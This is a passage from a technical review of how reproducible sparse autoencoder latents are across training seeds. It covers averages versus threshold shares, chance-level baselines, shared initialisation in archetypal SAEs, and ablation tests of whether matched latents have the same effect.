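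| Cosine of the pair | Number of pairs | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.11–0.20 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.20–0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

The ratings rise steadily with the cosine, which is good evidence that the average reflects more than geometry. But the top range contains 83% of all pairs and extends from well below the usual matching threshold to identical directions, so we can't tell from its rating of 8.3 whether a pair at 0.65 has the same meaning in both runs.

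### What an average hides

Like the MMCS, the MCC can be the same for very different dictionaries. The table gives some invented cases, with the share of pairs that pass a threshold of 0.7:

| Cosines of the matched pairs | Average | Share at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% |
| 73% at 0.97, 27% at 0.33 | 0.80 | 73% |
| 36% at 1.00, 64% at 0.69 | 0.80 | 36% |
| 56% at 0.97, 44% at 0.33 | 0.69 | 56% |
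| All at 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% |

An average of 0.69 is compatible with no shared latents at all. The average can even rank two SAEs in the opposite order from the share, as the third and fourth rows show. If $A$ is the average and all similarities lie between 0 and 1, the share $S(\tau)$ at threshold $\tau$ satisfies

$$\frac{A - \tau}{1 - \tau} \;\le\; S(\tau) \;\le\; \frac{A}{\tau}.$$

A mean correlation of 0.80 guarantees only that at least a third of the matched pairs reach 0.7. The share is lowest when every pair that reaches this threshold has a correlation of 1 and every other pair falls just below 0.7.

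The counts in Song and colleagues' table of explanation ratings imply that between 54% and 83% of the pairs from their own SAEs reach 0.7. The upper limit is 83% because only that many pairs exceed 0.58. At least 54% must reach 0.7 for the average to be 0.82, given where the other pairs lie. This range includes the 75% that Gerasimov and colleagues found with a decoder-only rule and lies above the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found with their stricter rule.

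Reporting the median and the share of pairs above a threshold can remove most of the ambiguity in a mean correlation. In *PhysSAE*, the mean is about 0.35, the median is 0.33, and only 1.5% of pairs exceed 0.7, so nearly all the pairs are poor matches.

### Is TopK or ReLU more consistent?

Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs far more consistent than standard ReLU SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite on GPT-2, even at the same level of sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU SAEs more consistent, with 81% of latents stable, compared with 52% for TopK. Song and colleagues' preprint obscured the disagreement by attributing Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30%, which came from TopK SAEs, to standard SAEs. The published version no longer makes this error.

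The difference between an average and a share is an obvious suspect, but it probably isn't responsible. For non-negative similarities, the average is the area under the curve of shares:

$$A = \int_0^1 S(\tau)\, d\tau$$

If one type of SAE has a higher share $S(\tau)$ at every threshold, it must also have a higher average. Gerasimov and colleagues found that more latents reappear in nearly all runs for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs at every threshold they tried. This measure isn't quite $S(\tau)$, but it would be surprising if TopK had the higher average.

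The pairing rule isn't responsible either, since nearest-neighbour pairing and one-to-one assignment matched almost the same latents in their SAEs. The encoder also isn't responsible, because ReLU comes out ahead both under Paulo and Belrose's rule, which includes the encoder, and under Gerasimov and colleagues' rule, which doesn't.

Dead latents are a more likely explanation for the low scores. PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, so dead latents lower it, and Song and colleagues found more of them in their standard and JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia than in their TopK and Gated ones. Gated SAEs also use a penalty on activations, yet they scored 0.74, so the penalty alone doesn't make an SAE inconsistent. Gerasimov and colleagues, by contrast, gave dead latents an extra training signal.

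Dead latents would have to make up about half of the standard SAE's dictionary to explain the whole gap on Pythia. That is the share needed to bring the average down to 0.47 if the live latents matched as well as TopK's, at 0.82, and the dead ones scored about 0.13, roughly what random directions would. Dead latents also can't be the only cause of low scores, because the ReLU SAEs in *PhysSAE* had practically none and still averaged only 0.35. But those SAEs were very dense, with 15 to 28% of latents active on each input, and came from small networks that solve physics equations.

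The number of active latents probably matters too, since Gerasimov and colleagues and Lim and colleagues both found that stability falls as it rises. A comparison between a sparse TopK SAE and a dense ReLU SAE could therefore favour TopK for reasons unrelated to SAE type. Greater sparsity in the ReLU SAEs doesn't explain Gerasimov and colleagues' result, because their ReLU SAEs were more stable than even a much sparser TopK SAE.

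Short training seems a less likely cause. Song and colleagues used half as many tokens as Gerasimov and colleagues, but in smaller batches, so their SAEs went through about 244,000 updates instead of 122,000. Initialization could matter more, because changing the starting weights and decoder constraint halved the average in Jedryszek and Crook's digit SAEs.

The studies also differ in the language models they used. Both studies that favour ReLU used GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found ReLU ahead of BatchTopK on Pythia and Gemma too, but it varied the amount of training data instead of the seed, and its SAEs may have shared their starting weights. On the image model in *Beyond SAEs*, the two types had nearly the same average decoder cosine.

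Artificial data with only positive coefficients remove the handicap that ReLU had in Song and colleagues' basic test. *Beyond SAEs* used such data, with about 60 active directions in 768 dimensions, and measured the average cosine with the true directions after one-to-one assignment:

| True directions | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
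| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Here ReLU SAEs do at least as well at every size, and much better at intermediate sizes. The theorem's restriction to codes with a fixed number of active latents therefore does not indicate that ReLU SAEs are worse at finding the true directions. The question is still open for language models. Training both SAE types on the same layer with similar numbers of active latents, and averaging only over live latents, would separate the effect of SAE type from the most likely alternative explanations.

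## What similarity chance and shared starting points produce

Judging an average cosine of 0.35 between matched latents requires knowing the average for two unrelated dictionaries. Matching pairs each latent with the best of thousands of candidates, so even random directions average above zero. Two runs that start from the same weights can have a far higher average, even if they learned nothing in common during training.

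### The best match among random directions

The cosine between a fixed unit vector and a random one in $n$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M. If we rotate the axes so that the fixed vector is $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, the cosine is the random vector's first coordinate. This coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages 0. The squares of the $n$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/n$, and the standard deviation is the square root of that.

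A latent can choose from $m$ such directions. The probability that a single random cosine exceeds $t$ is at most $e^{-nt^2/2}$, so the expected number of candidates above $t$ is at most $m\,e^{-nt^2/2}$. This bound falls to 1 at

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}.$$

For 768 dimensions and 32,768 latents, $\ln m$ is 10.4 and $t$ is about 0.165. The formula overshoots a little because the exponential bound overestimates the tail. A more exact calculation gives an average best cosine of 0.149, or 0.155 using absolute values. This average is the chance level of the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS). One-to-one assignment gives a slightly lower average because not every latent can be matched to its most similar counterpart.

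The chance level depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the size of the dictionary, which enters only through its logarithm. Doubling the dictionary size raises the chance level from 0.149 to 0.155, while halving the number of dimensions raises it to 0.21.

Paulo and Belrose trained their main SAEs in this setting. The latents on which their encoder and decoder assignments disagreed had an average similarity of 0.33, more than twice the chance level. These poor matches may exceed chance because the paired latents share part of a concept. The learned directions may also be crowded into a smaller part of the space, since random directions confined to about 150 dimensions would reach 0.33 too.

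### Averages need a correction, but shares rarely do

The chance that two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine of at least 0.7 is about $10^{-114}$. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents have about a billion pairs, so the expected number of accidental matches is below $10^{-100}$. Paulo and Belrose's shared fraction of 42% therefore needs no correction for random matches.

An average does need the correction. If half the latents have a perfect match and the other half score 0.15 by chance, the average is 0.575. Rescaling it so that chance becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1 recovers the half:

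$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.575 - 0.15}{1 - 0.15} = 0.5$$

In very small spaces, the share of latents that match also needs correcting for chance. Song and colleagues' basic test had 16 directions in 8 dimensions. Two random directions in 8 dimensions have an absolute cosine of at least 0.7 about 3.6% of the time, so 44% of latents would have a match that good among 16 random candidates. A threshold that excludes chance matches on a language model can therefore allow many in a toy experiment.

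Chance similarity between codes has no such simple formula, because it depends on how often each latent fires. It can instead be estimated by repeating the measurement with arbitrary partners. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) does this for SAEs on a model that predicts deaths in hospital, comparing three seeds and reporting a random score beside each actual one. The random version runs the same search with the same number of candidates per latent, but draws the candidates at random instead of by decoder similarity. The number of candidates has to be the same because a longer search finds better matches even among unrelated latents.

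### Scores reported against chance

Two ICML 2026 workshop studies make this comparison routine for decoder directions. Liu derives the chance level of MMCS from the order statistics for the largest of many random draws. The predictions were within 0.03% of simulated values in 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

Liu's main experiment used a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, with 128-dimensional activations. The SAEs' reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, when decoders from different seeds still agreed no better than random dictionaries. For TopK SAEs, agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, which is 2.44 times chance.

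On Pythia-410M, Liu varied the dictionary size from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of dimensions they fill. With enough training, similarity reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance at every size, so an apparent limit on the size of stable dictionaries disappeared.

These ratios are hard to compare because the chance levels differ. Chance in the arithmetic experiment must have been about 0.30, so perfect agreement would have been only 3.3 times chance. On Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, chance is about 0.11 for a dictionary of a few thousand latents, so a ratio of 4.5 means agreement of about 0.5. The experiment with the higher ratio therefore probably had the lower agreement. The rescaled score avoids this problem and is about 0.61 for the arithmetic model and 0.44 for Pythia-410M.

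Liu also found that a score far above chance can be temporary. Resampling dead latents (restarting them during training) raised MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, but MMCS then fell below the level of SAEs trained without resampling. Liu calls this "a phantom consistency artifact". It may happen because resampling usually points a dead latent at an input that the SAE reconstructs badly. If two runs reconstruct the same inputs badly, their restarted latents will point the same way before any further training.

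*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports every stability score next to the chance level for that metric. When training used little compute and a stored set of activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training raised the agreement between decoders, but agreement between activations and between the latents' effects lagged behind. The paper therefore recommends reporting reconstruction, decoder matching relative to chance, agreement of activations on held-out data, and a test with known directions or a downstream task.

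Scores from different pairs of seeds are dependent. Nine SAEs form 36 pairs, and each SAE appears in eight of them, so one unusual run affects eight scores. An error bar computed as if the 36 scores were independent will be too narrow.

Random directions can reconstruct activations quite well, which helps explain how SAEs can combine good reconstruction with chance-level agreement. Li froze SAE decoder directions at their random starting values and trained only the encoder and biases. In one setting, with 3,072 latents on the image model DINOv2, these SAEs left 10.7% of the variance unexplained and used 389 active latents per token, compared with 4.5% and 76 for ordinary SAEs.

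*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also includes a frozen decoder among its baselines. Two SAEs with frozen random decoders from different seeds would agree exactly at chance level. The baselines still scored close to trained SAEs at predicting a label from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and at changing the model's behaviour by editing latents (0.73 against 0.72). Measuring agreement across seeds can therefore detect a random decoder when these other tests would not.

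### Why random directions are too weak a baseline

Activation vectors often share a large mean and vary much more along some directions than others. Dictionaries that reflect only this overall shape will score higher on similarity than a baseline of uniformly random directions.

The mean alone can greatly change cosine similarity. The vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, $(10, 0)$, leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, whose cosine is −1.

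Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, measured this effect with k-means, which sorts data into clusters and represents each by its average, or centroid. On layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the average cosine between two centroids was 0.362. Subtracting the mean activation first reduced it to 0.002. On DINOv2, the average fell from 0.298 to −0.001. They compare the uncentred centroids to stars in a distant galaxy, which all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth however far apart they are.

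To see what this does to a matching score, suppose every decoder direction has the same component $a$ along the mean direction $\hat\mu$ and is otherwise random:

$$d = a\,\hat\mu + \sqrt{1 - a^2}\; w, \qquad d \cdot d' = a^2 + (1 - a^2)\, w \cdot w'$$

Here $w$ and $w'$ are random unit vectors perpendicular to $\hat\mu$. With $a^2 = 0.362$ and 4,096 latents, the average best cosine is about $0.362 + 0.638 \times 0.13 = 0.45$, compared with 0.13 without the common component. The share of latents above 0.7 would still be practically zero, because $w \cdot w'$ would have to exceed 0.53. The threshold stops excluding chance matches only when $a^2$ gets close to 0.7.

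Ordinary SAEs should suffer less from this, since their offset $b$ can absorb the mean. A single dot product is enough to check. The average cosine over all pairs of latents from two dictionaries equals the dot product of their average decoder directions:

$$\frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i,j} d_i \cdot d'_j = \bar d \cdot \bar d'$$

If this is near zero, a common mean isn't inflating the score.

Directions can also be crowded together without having a mean in common. If they fill only $r$ of the $n$ dimensions, the chance level depends on $r$. For 32,768 latents:

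| Dimensions that the directions fill | Average best cosine by chance |
|---|---|
| 768 | 0.15 |
| 256 | 0.26 |
| 128 | 0.36 |
| 64 | 0.49 |

In practice the directions fill every dimension, but unevenly. If $\lambda_k$ is their variance along the $k$-th principal axis, a reasonable stand-in for $r$ is

$$r \approx \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

For example, if half the variance lies in 50 of 768 dimensions and the other half is spread evenly over the rest, $r$ is about 187 and the chance level is roughly 0.3, close to the 0.33 similarity of Paulo and Belrose's poor matches.

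Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the decoder directions in their GPT-2 SAEs. It was about 80% of the 768 dimensions for stable latents and 59 to 65% for unstable ones. If the unstable latents' directions were random and spread evenly over that many dimensions, their chance level would be 0.18 to 0.19 instead of 0.14. This correction is modest, but their measure of effective rank gives more weight to weakly used dimensions than the formula above does, so it probably understates how concentrated the directions are.

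### Controls that keep more of the structure

A better baseline copies the overall shape of the activations but leaves out the features. Li built one by drawing artificial tokens from a normal distribution with the covariance of the real ones and training "surrogate" SAEs on them. With a mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, such a token is

$$\tilde x = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2} g,$$

where $g$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The artificial tokens vary along the same directions as the real ones and by the same amounts. They contain no sparse features for an SAE to find, since any structure beyond the mean and covariance is gone.

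On DINOv2, with 3,072 latents, the surrogate SAEs needed 376 active latents per token, five times as many as the SAEs trained on real tokens, and still left more variance unexplained (7.4% against 4.5%). Li used the surrogates to test whether edits carry over between SAEs, and almost none did. Training two surrogates from different seeds and matching their latents would show how much agreement the covariance alone can produce.

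Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. They call this a "dead-salmon" control, after a brain-imaging experiment that found apparent activity in a dead salmon. They used the same architecture, SAE settings and training procedure as for the trained GPT-2, so any difference must come from what the language model had learned.

Over a wide range of cosine thresholds, the trained model's SAEs kept a large stable fraction, while the stable fraction for the untrained, random model collapsed, leaving mostly unstable latents. Latents from the random model could still get high scores for automatic interpretation, in which a language model explains what a latent responds to and then uses the explanation to predict where it fires. Unlike plausible explanations, stability distinguished the trained model from the random one.

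A random transformer's activations still have some sparse, repeatable structure that an SAE could learn, because the model processes real text and each token has its own embedding. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had 16,384 latents, so different runs may have learned latents for different tokens. The control shows that the trained model's high stability isn't automatic, but the random model's low stability could partly reflect a dictionary too small for its inputs.

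Each baseline removes something different:

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random unit vectors | Number of latents and dimensions | Everything learned, and the shape of the activations |
| SAE with a frozen random decoder | Real activations and a trained encoder | Learned decoder directions |
| SAE trained on Gaussian tokens | The activations' covariance | Sparse features |
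| SAE trained on a random transformer | Real text and the model's architecture | What the model learned |
| Trained SAEs with shuffled partners | Both learned dictionaries | The matching |

Comparing against random vectors requires no extra training and is enough to identify chance-level scores like those in Liu's early epochs. The Gaussian and random-transformer controls require extra training runs, but a moderate average such as 0.35 is hard to interpret without one of them.

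### Runs that start from the same weights

None of these baselines helps if the two SAEs had the same starting weights. If two decoder directions each drift from a common start until their cosine with it is $c$, their cosine with each other is still about $c^2$, even if the two runs learned nothing in common. The limit of 0.8 in one of the baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives 0.64, and the 0.895 measured in *Feature Lottery?* gives 0.80.

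Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used collection, started from the same random seed. They think the positive results of *Mechanistic Permutability*, which matched Gemma Scope latents between neighbouring layers, probably depend on this shared seed. For example, latent 17 at one layer and latent 17 at the next began with identical directions, so a match between them may be left over from initialisation.

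Matched latents that have the same index in both runs, like those in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, give a simple test for whether the runs shared a starting point. If the runs started independently, the matching is like a random permutation, which leaves each of its $m$ items in place with probability $1/m$. On average, only one matched pair then has the same index, whatever the dictionary's size. Dozens of such pairs are therefore strong evidence of a shared starting point. The test needs only the list of matches, so it can be used on published SAEs whose training details are unknown.

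"Different seeds" also means different things in different studies. Brzozowski and Chung checked Song and colleagues' code and found that all their runs saw the same batches in the same order. Here is what varied between runs in five studies:

| Study | Starting weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Different | Same, in the same order |
| Song and colleagues | Different | Same, in the same order |
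| Gerasimov and colleagues | Different | Same, in the same order |
| Braun and colleagues | Different | Different samples |
| Archetypal SAEs | Same decoder, different encoder | Same data, in a different order |

The last row is the odd one out, and it concerns a method designed to make SAEs more stable.

### Archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argued in *Archetypal SAE* that SAEs are unstable because training can move a decoder direction anywhere, including far from any real activation. To prevent this, an archetypal SAE makes each decoder direction a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1.

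Storing a weight for every activation would be impractical, so they first reduced the data to 32,000 k-means centroids. A relaxed version lets each direction move a limited distance $\delta$ away from the weighted average:

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1, \quad \|\Lambda_i\| \le \delta$$

The rows of $C$ are the centroids and the rows of $D$ are the decoder directions. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but keeps $C$ fixed.

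Their stability score, the average cosine under the best one-to-one assignment with either sign allowed, is equivalent to the mean correlation coefficient. They compared runs with different seeds on DINOv2, using dictionaries of 2,000 directions:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 84% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 90% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 90% | 0.54 |
| Convex NMF, an older method that also averages data points | 55% | 0.93 |
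| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89% | 0.93 |

On these figures, the relaxed archetypal SAE reconstructs almost as well as a TopK SAE and is as stable as the older method. Random directions would score only about 0.12, so chance can't explain the 0.93.

Brzozowski and Chung argue that a shared starting point can make latents similar across runs. In the published pseudocode for archetypal SAEs, $W$ starts as an identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so each latent initially equals one centroid. The centroids are the same in every run, so two archetypal SAEs have a stability of 1 before training, while two TopK SAEs start at chance.

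They tested this on DINOv2 activations for pictures of rabbits, taken from Fel and colleagues' own example notebook, and on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. One of their SAEs was an ordinary TopK SAE that started from the k-means centroids, without the archetypal constraint. The table converts their distances to average cosines:

| SAE | DINOv2: average cosine | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia: average cosine | Pythia: variance explained |
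|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 | 57% | 0.80 | 94% |
| Archetypal, k-means start | 0.76 | 54% | 0.83 | 76% |
| TopK, k-means start | 0.93 | 57% | 0.89 | 91% |

The shared starting point was enough to produce high scores, and the archetypal constraint lowered them. Archetypal dictionaries that began identical had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 by the end of training on DINOv2. Brzozowski and Chung also report that an archetypal SAE with the constraint switched off gave exactly the same results as the TopK SAE with the k-means start, but this isn't additional evidence because the two are the same computation.

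When runs share a starting point, a high score can't show whether the constraint would make runs from different starting points converge. Brzozowski and Chung call such convergence "stabilization" and distinguish it from stability, which is agreement at the end of training, whatever its cause. To measure stabilization, they gave archetypal SAEs random starting weights in $W$ and $\Lambda$ and tracked the average highest cosine during training on Pythia. It rose from about 0.12, close to the chance level of 0.13 for 4,096 latents, to 0.65 after 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs scored higher, at 0.83, even though the archetypal runs still shared the same centroids.

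This is good evidence that the constraint doesn't cause convergence on language models. The evidence is weaker for vision models, where Fel and colleagues made their claim, because Brzozowski and Chung ran the random-start test only on Pythia. The archetypal SAE also reconstructed Pythia's activations poorly, and Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from it on text either. Brzozowski and Chung used one image class and one language-model layer, and did not search over settings.

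Fel and colleagues' theoretical argument doesn't fill the gap. They prove that if two data sets $A$ and $A'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, archetypal dictionaries of $k$ directions built from them satisfy

$$\|D - D'\|_F \le \sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{k}\,\min\big(\|A\|_F, \|A'\|_F\big).$$

The second term doesn't shrink when the data sets become identical. A weighted average of data points can't be longer than the longest of them, so any two dictionaries built from the same data satisfy this bound, no matter how different their directions are.

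Uncentred activations would also inflate the cosines between archetypal directions, whether or not the runs agreed, because their centroids all point partly along the mean. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the data by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or library.

Fel and colleagues report a stable rank of 5.89 for the relaxed archetypal dictionary, so no single direction accounts for more than $1/5.89$, or 17%, of the total squared length of its decoder directions. If those directions have unit length, their average cosine with one another can't exceed 0.17. The common mean therefore can't explain a stability of 0.93 by itself, and the common start remains the likelier cause.

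Standardising each coordinate would remove the mean but also change the angles between decoder directions. The vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular. If the second coordinate has three times the standard deviation of the first, standardising turns them into multiples of $(1, 1/3)$ and $(1, -1/3)$, whose cosine is 0.8. The result also depends on the choice of axes, which is largely arbitrary in a language model's residual stream. Li subtracts the mean and divides every coordinate by the same number, which leaves those angles unchanged.

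Starting every run from the same centroids is still a legitimate way to get a reproducible dictionary, as is reusing a random seed. Archetypal SAEs may also have other advantages. In a test on DINOv2 with collages of known objects, a single latent identified whether an object was present with an average accuracy of 95% for archetypal SAEs and 81% for TopK SAEs. That result doesn't depend on comparing seeds, so the ablation doesn't affect it.

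## What a match shows, and what a missing match shows

A shared fraction does not establish that matched latents do the same thing, or that the other SAE lacks whatever an unmatched latent stood for.

### Removing a latent and its match

Li tested whether matched latents do the same thing by removing them. To ablate a latent, Li subtracted its contribution $z_i d_i$ from every image token at one layer of a vision model and ran the later layers on what remained. The effect $\delta_i$ is the resulting change in the model's output. Li then ablated the latent's match, using the other SAE, and compared the two effects over a set of images:

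$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta'_{\pi(i)} - \delta_i\|^2}{\sum \|\delta_i\|^2}$$

This output error is 0 if both ablations change the output identically, and 1 if ablating the match changes nothing. A pair passes if its error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the original effect. For example, a pair just passes if ablating the match changes the output in the same direction as ablating the original latent, but half as much.

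Li used two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in three settings. Each setting had five SAEs trained from different seeds. Li sampled 128 latents from each SAE and took their one-to-one matches by decoder cosine in each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. Li measured the errors on 500 photographs that none of the SAEs had been trained on.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
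|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active latents per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Share of those that pass | 59% | 79% | 89% |
| Latents whose match passes in all four other SAEs, of 640 | 50 | 211 | 368 |

Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, so the usual threshold didn't reject any good matches here, but it accepted many bad ones. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs above the threshold failed, although most studies would count all 512 as shared.

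A pair is very unlikely to pass by luck. None of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting when the second SAE had frozen random decoder directions, and one of 5,120 pairs passed when the second SAE was trained on Gaussian tokens. Li also kept the trained SAEs but gave each latent another latent's match, and none of those 4,608 pairs passed. Li then copied each SAE and moved the encoder directions and biases to different latents while leaving the decoder directions in place. None of these pairs passed, even though each latent had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with its match.

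The pass rates depend on the bound of 0.25, which Li chose before measuring the three settings. With a bound of 0.1 they fall to 7.5%, 34% and 61%, and with 0.5 they rise to 16%, 46% and 75%. The rates hardly depend on which images are used, since a fresh set of 500 changed each count by at most 12 pairs.

Some latents match across training runs much more often than others. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, but 50 of the 640 latents passed with all four of the other SAEs. If every latent had the same independent 12% chance with each SAE, almost none would have passed with all four.

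### What a pair needs in order to pass

Running the later layers for every ablation is slow. Li therefore also compared the two contributions directly at the edited layer, which took about 0.01 seconds per pair at layer 6 of DINOv2 instead of 1.08. This layer error is the same ratio as before, with the latents' contributions in place of their effects on the output. Decoder directions have length 1, so the squared difference between the contributions, summed over tokens $t$, is

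$$\sum_t \|z'(t)\, d' - z(t)\, d\|^2 = \sum_t z'(t)^2 + \sum_t z(t)^2 - 2\,(d \cdot d') \sum_t z(t)\, z'(t).$$

Dividing by $\sum_t z(t)^2$ gives

$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2 r c \rho,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the code cosine and $r$ is the length of the match's code divided by the length of the original latent's code. All three have to be close to 1 for the error to be small:

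| Decoder cosine $c$ | Code cosine $\rho$ | Code length ratio $r$ | Layer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 |

For given cosines, the error is lowest when $r = c\rho$, and it is then $1 - (c\rho)^2$. An error of at most 0.25 therefore requires

$$c\rho \ge \sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.866.$$

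A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 can't meet this condition. Even if its latents fire on the same tokens in exact proportion, the error is at least $1 - 0.49 = 0.51$. The usual threshold corresponds to an error bound of roughly 0.5, and only when the latents' codes match perfectly.

The condition is also hard to meet in language models. Lim and colleagues report a median correlation of 0.90 for reproducible latents on Pythia-70m, which is nearly equal to the code cosine because most latents rarely fire. A pair at that median would need a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 to pass at the layer, and the half of pairs below the median would need an even higher one.

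The layer error can differ from the output error because later layers can shrink or amplify a difference. One pair at layer 6 of DINOv2 had a layer error of 0.33 but an output error of 0.24. A pair at layer 11 had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, and this discrepancy persisted on a third set of images. Such cases are rare. Predicting that a pair passes when its layer error is at most 0.25 was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

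Most of this accuracy comes from the codes. On the fresh images, a cut-off on the code cosine alone misclassified 41 to 57 pairs, while a cut-off on the length ratio alone misclassified 328 to 1,102. The fitted cut-off for the code cosine was about 0.93.

### Stricter cut-offs for the weights

Li also looked for cut-offs that use only the weights. The best were 0.96 for the decoder cosine and 0.71 for the encoder cosine. Li fixed them in a separate setting (DINOv2 at layer 11 with 6,144 latents) before measuring the other three. Across those three settings, 2,982 pairs met both cut-offs, and the effect failed to carry over in only 20 of them. The cut-offs also rejected 189 pairs whose effect did carry over.

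The encoder cut-off is close to the usual 0.7, but the decoder cut-off is far stricter. This makes sense because the decoder cosine enters the layer error directly, while the encoder affects the error only through the activations. Two different encoder directions can produce similar activations if they differ mainly along directions in which the inputs hardly vary. For example, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ have a cosine of only 0.71, but on the inputs $(3, 0.1)$, $(4, 0.1)$ and $(5, -0.2)$, the first gives dot products of 3, 4 and 5 and the second gives 3.1, 4.1 and 4.8.

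These cut-offs shouldn't become a standard without further tests. They come from small ReLU SAEs on vision models, trained for 80 to 100 passes over the tokens of only 4,000 photographs. They also depend on the bound of 0.25 and on ablation as the edit. The pass rate varied from 12% to 70% between settings that differed in model, layer, dictionary size and number of active latents. The requirement that $c\rho$ be at least 0.866 is more general, because it follows from the definition of the layer error and applies to any SAE with unit-length decoder directions.

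Li's findings suggest that someone who wants to transfer an edit can save computation by running the full ablation only on pairs where the weight cut-offs and the layer error give different results, and accepting the shared result for the rest. In each setting, this would have required full ablations for only 37 to 68 of the 2,560 pairs, although 13 to 27 of the accepted results would have been wrong.

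### The same meaning with a different effect

Two latents can respond to the same concept without having interchangeable effects. Paulo and Belrose's pair of latents for percent signs had a similarity of 0.75. If the pair's decoder cosine was also about 0.75, the layer error would be at least 0.44, so the pair would fail at that layer even if both latents fired on the same percent signs.

Paulo and Belrose give detection scores for their examples, which measure how well a language model can tell from an explanation whether a text activates the latent. Half of the texts do, so guessing scores 0.5. The explanations in their two examples above the threshold score 0.94 to 0.99. In the three examples below it, the explanations for the first SAE score 0.85 to 0.91, but those for the second score only 0.46 to 0.56. In one of these three, with a similarity of 0.10, one latent's explanation is abbreviated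 country names in US Supreme Court citations, and the other's is a character or short string inside a longer word, often in a foreign language.

An explanation that scores about as well as guessing gives little information about what a latent responds to, so we can't conclude that the latents in these dissimilar pairs have two different, known meanings. Paulo and Belrose chose the pairs for this contrast, so the examples can show that a latent with a good explanation may lack a counterpart, but they can't show how often matched latents share a meaning.

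To check whether latents that pass the ablation test also keep their meaning, Li named latents after objects that people had outlined in the photographs. A latent got a name if one type of object accounted for at least half of its activation. More than nine in ten latents got none. Where both latents in a pair had names, the names agreed for all 201 pairs that passed the test and for 29 of the 30 that failed. These are too few pairs to settle the question, but the results fit the idea that latents can detect the same object and still change the model differently.

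### Which latents go unmatched

Many unmatched latents have clear explanations, so Paulo and Belrose conclude that a single SAE probably misses several interpretable features. Most latents with low similarity had low or average explanation scores, but some that appeared in only one SAE scored highly.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared what stable and unstable latents respond to in GPT-2. Unstable latents, which almost never reappear in other runs, tended to detect spelling, such as words that start with "Tro" or contain "wr". Stable latents more often detected phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from the explanations alone with 88% accuracy on a balanced set of 100.

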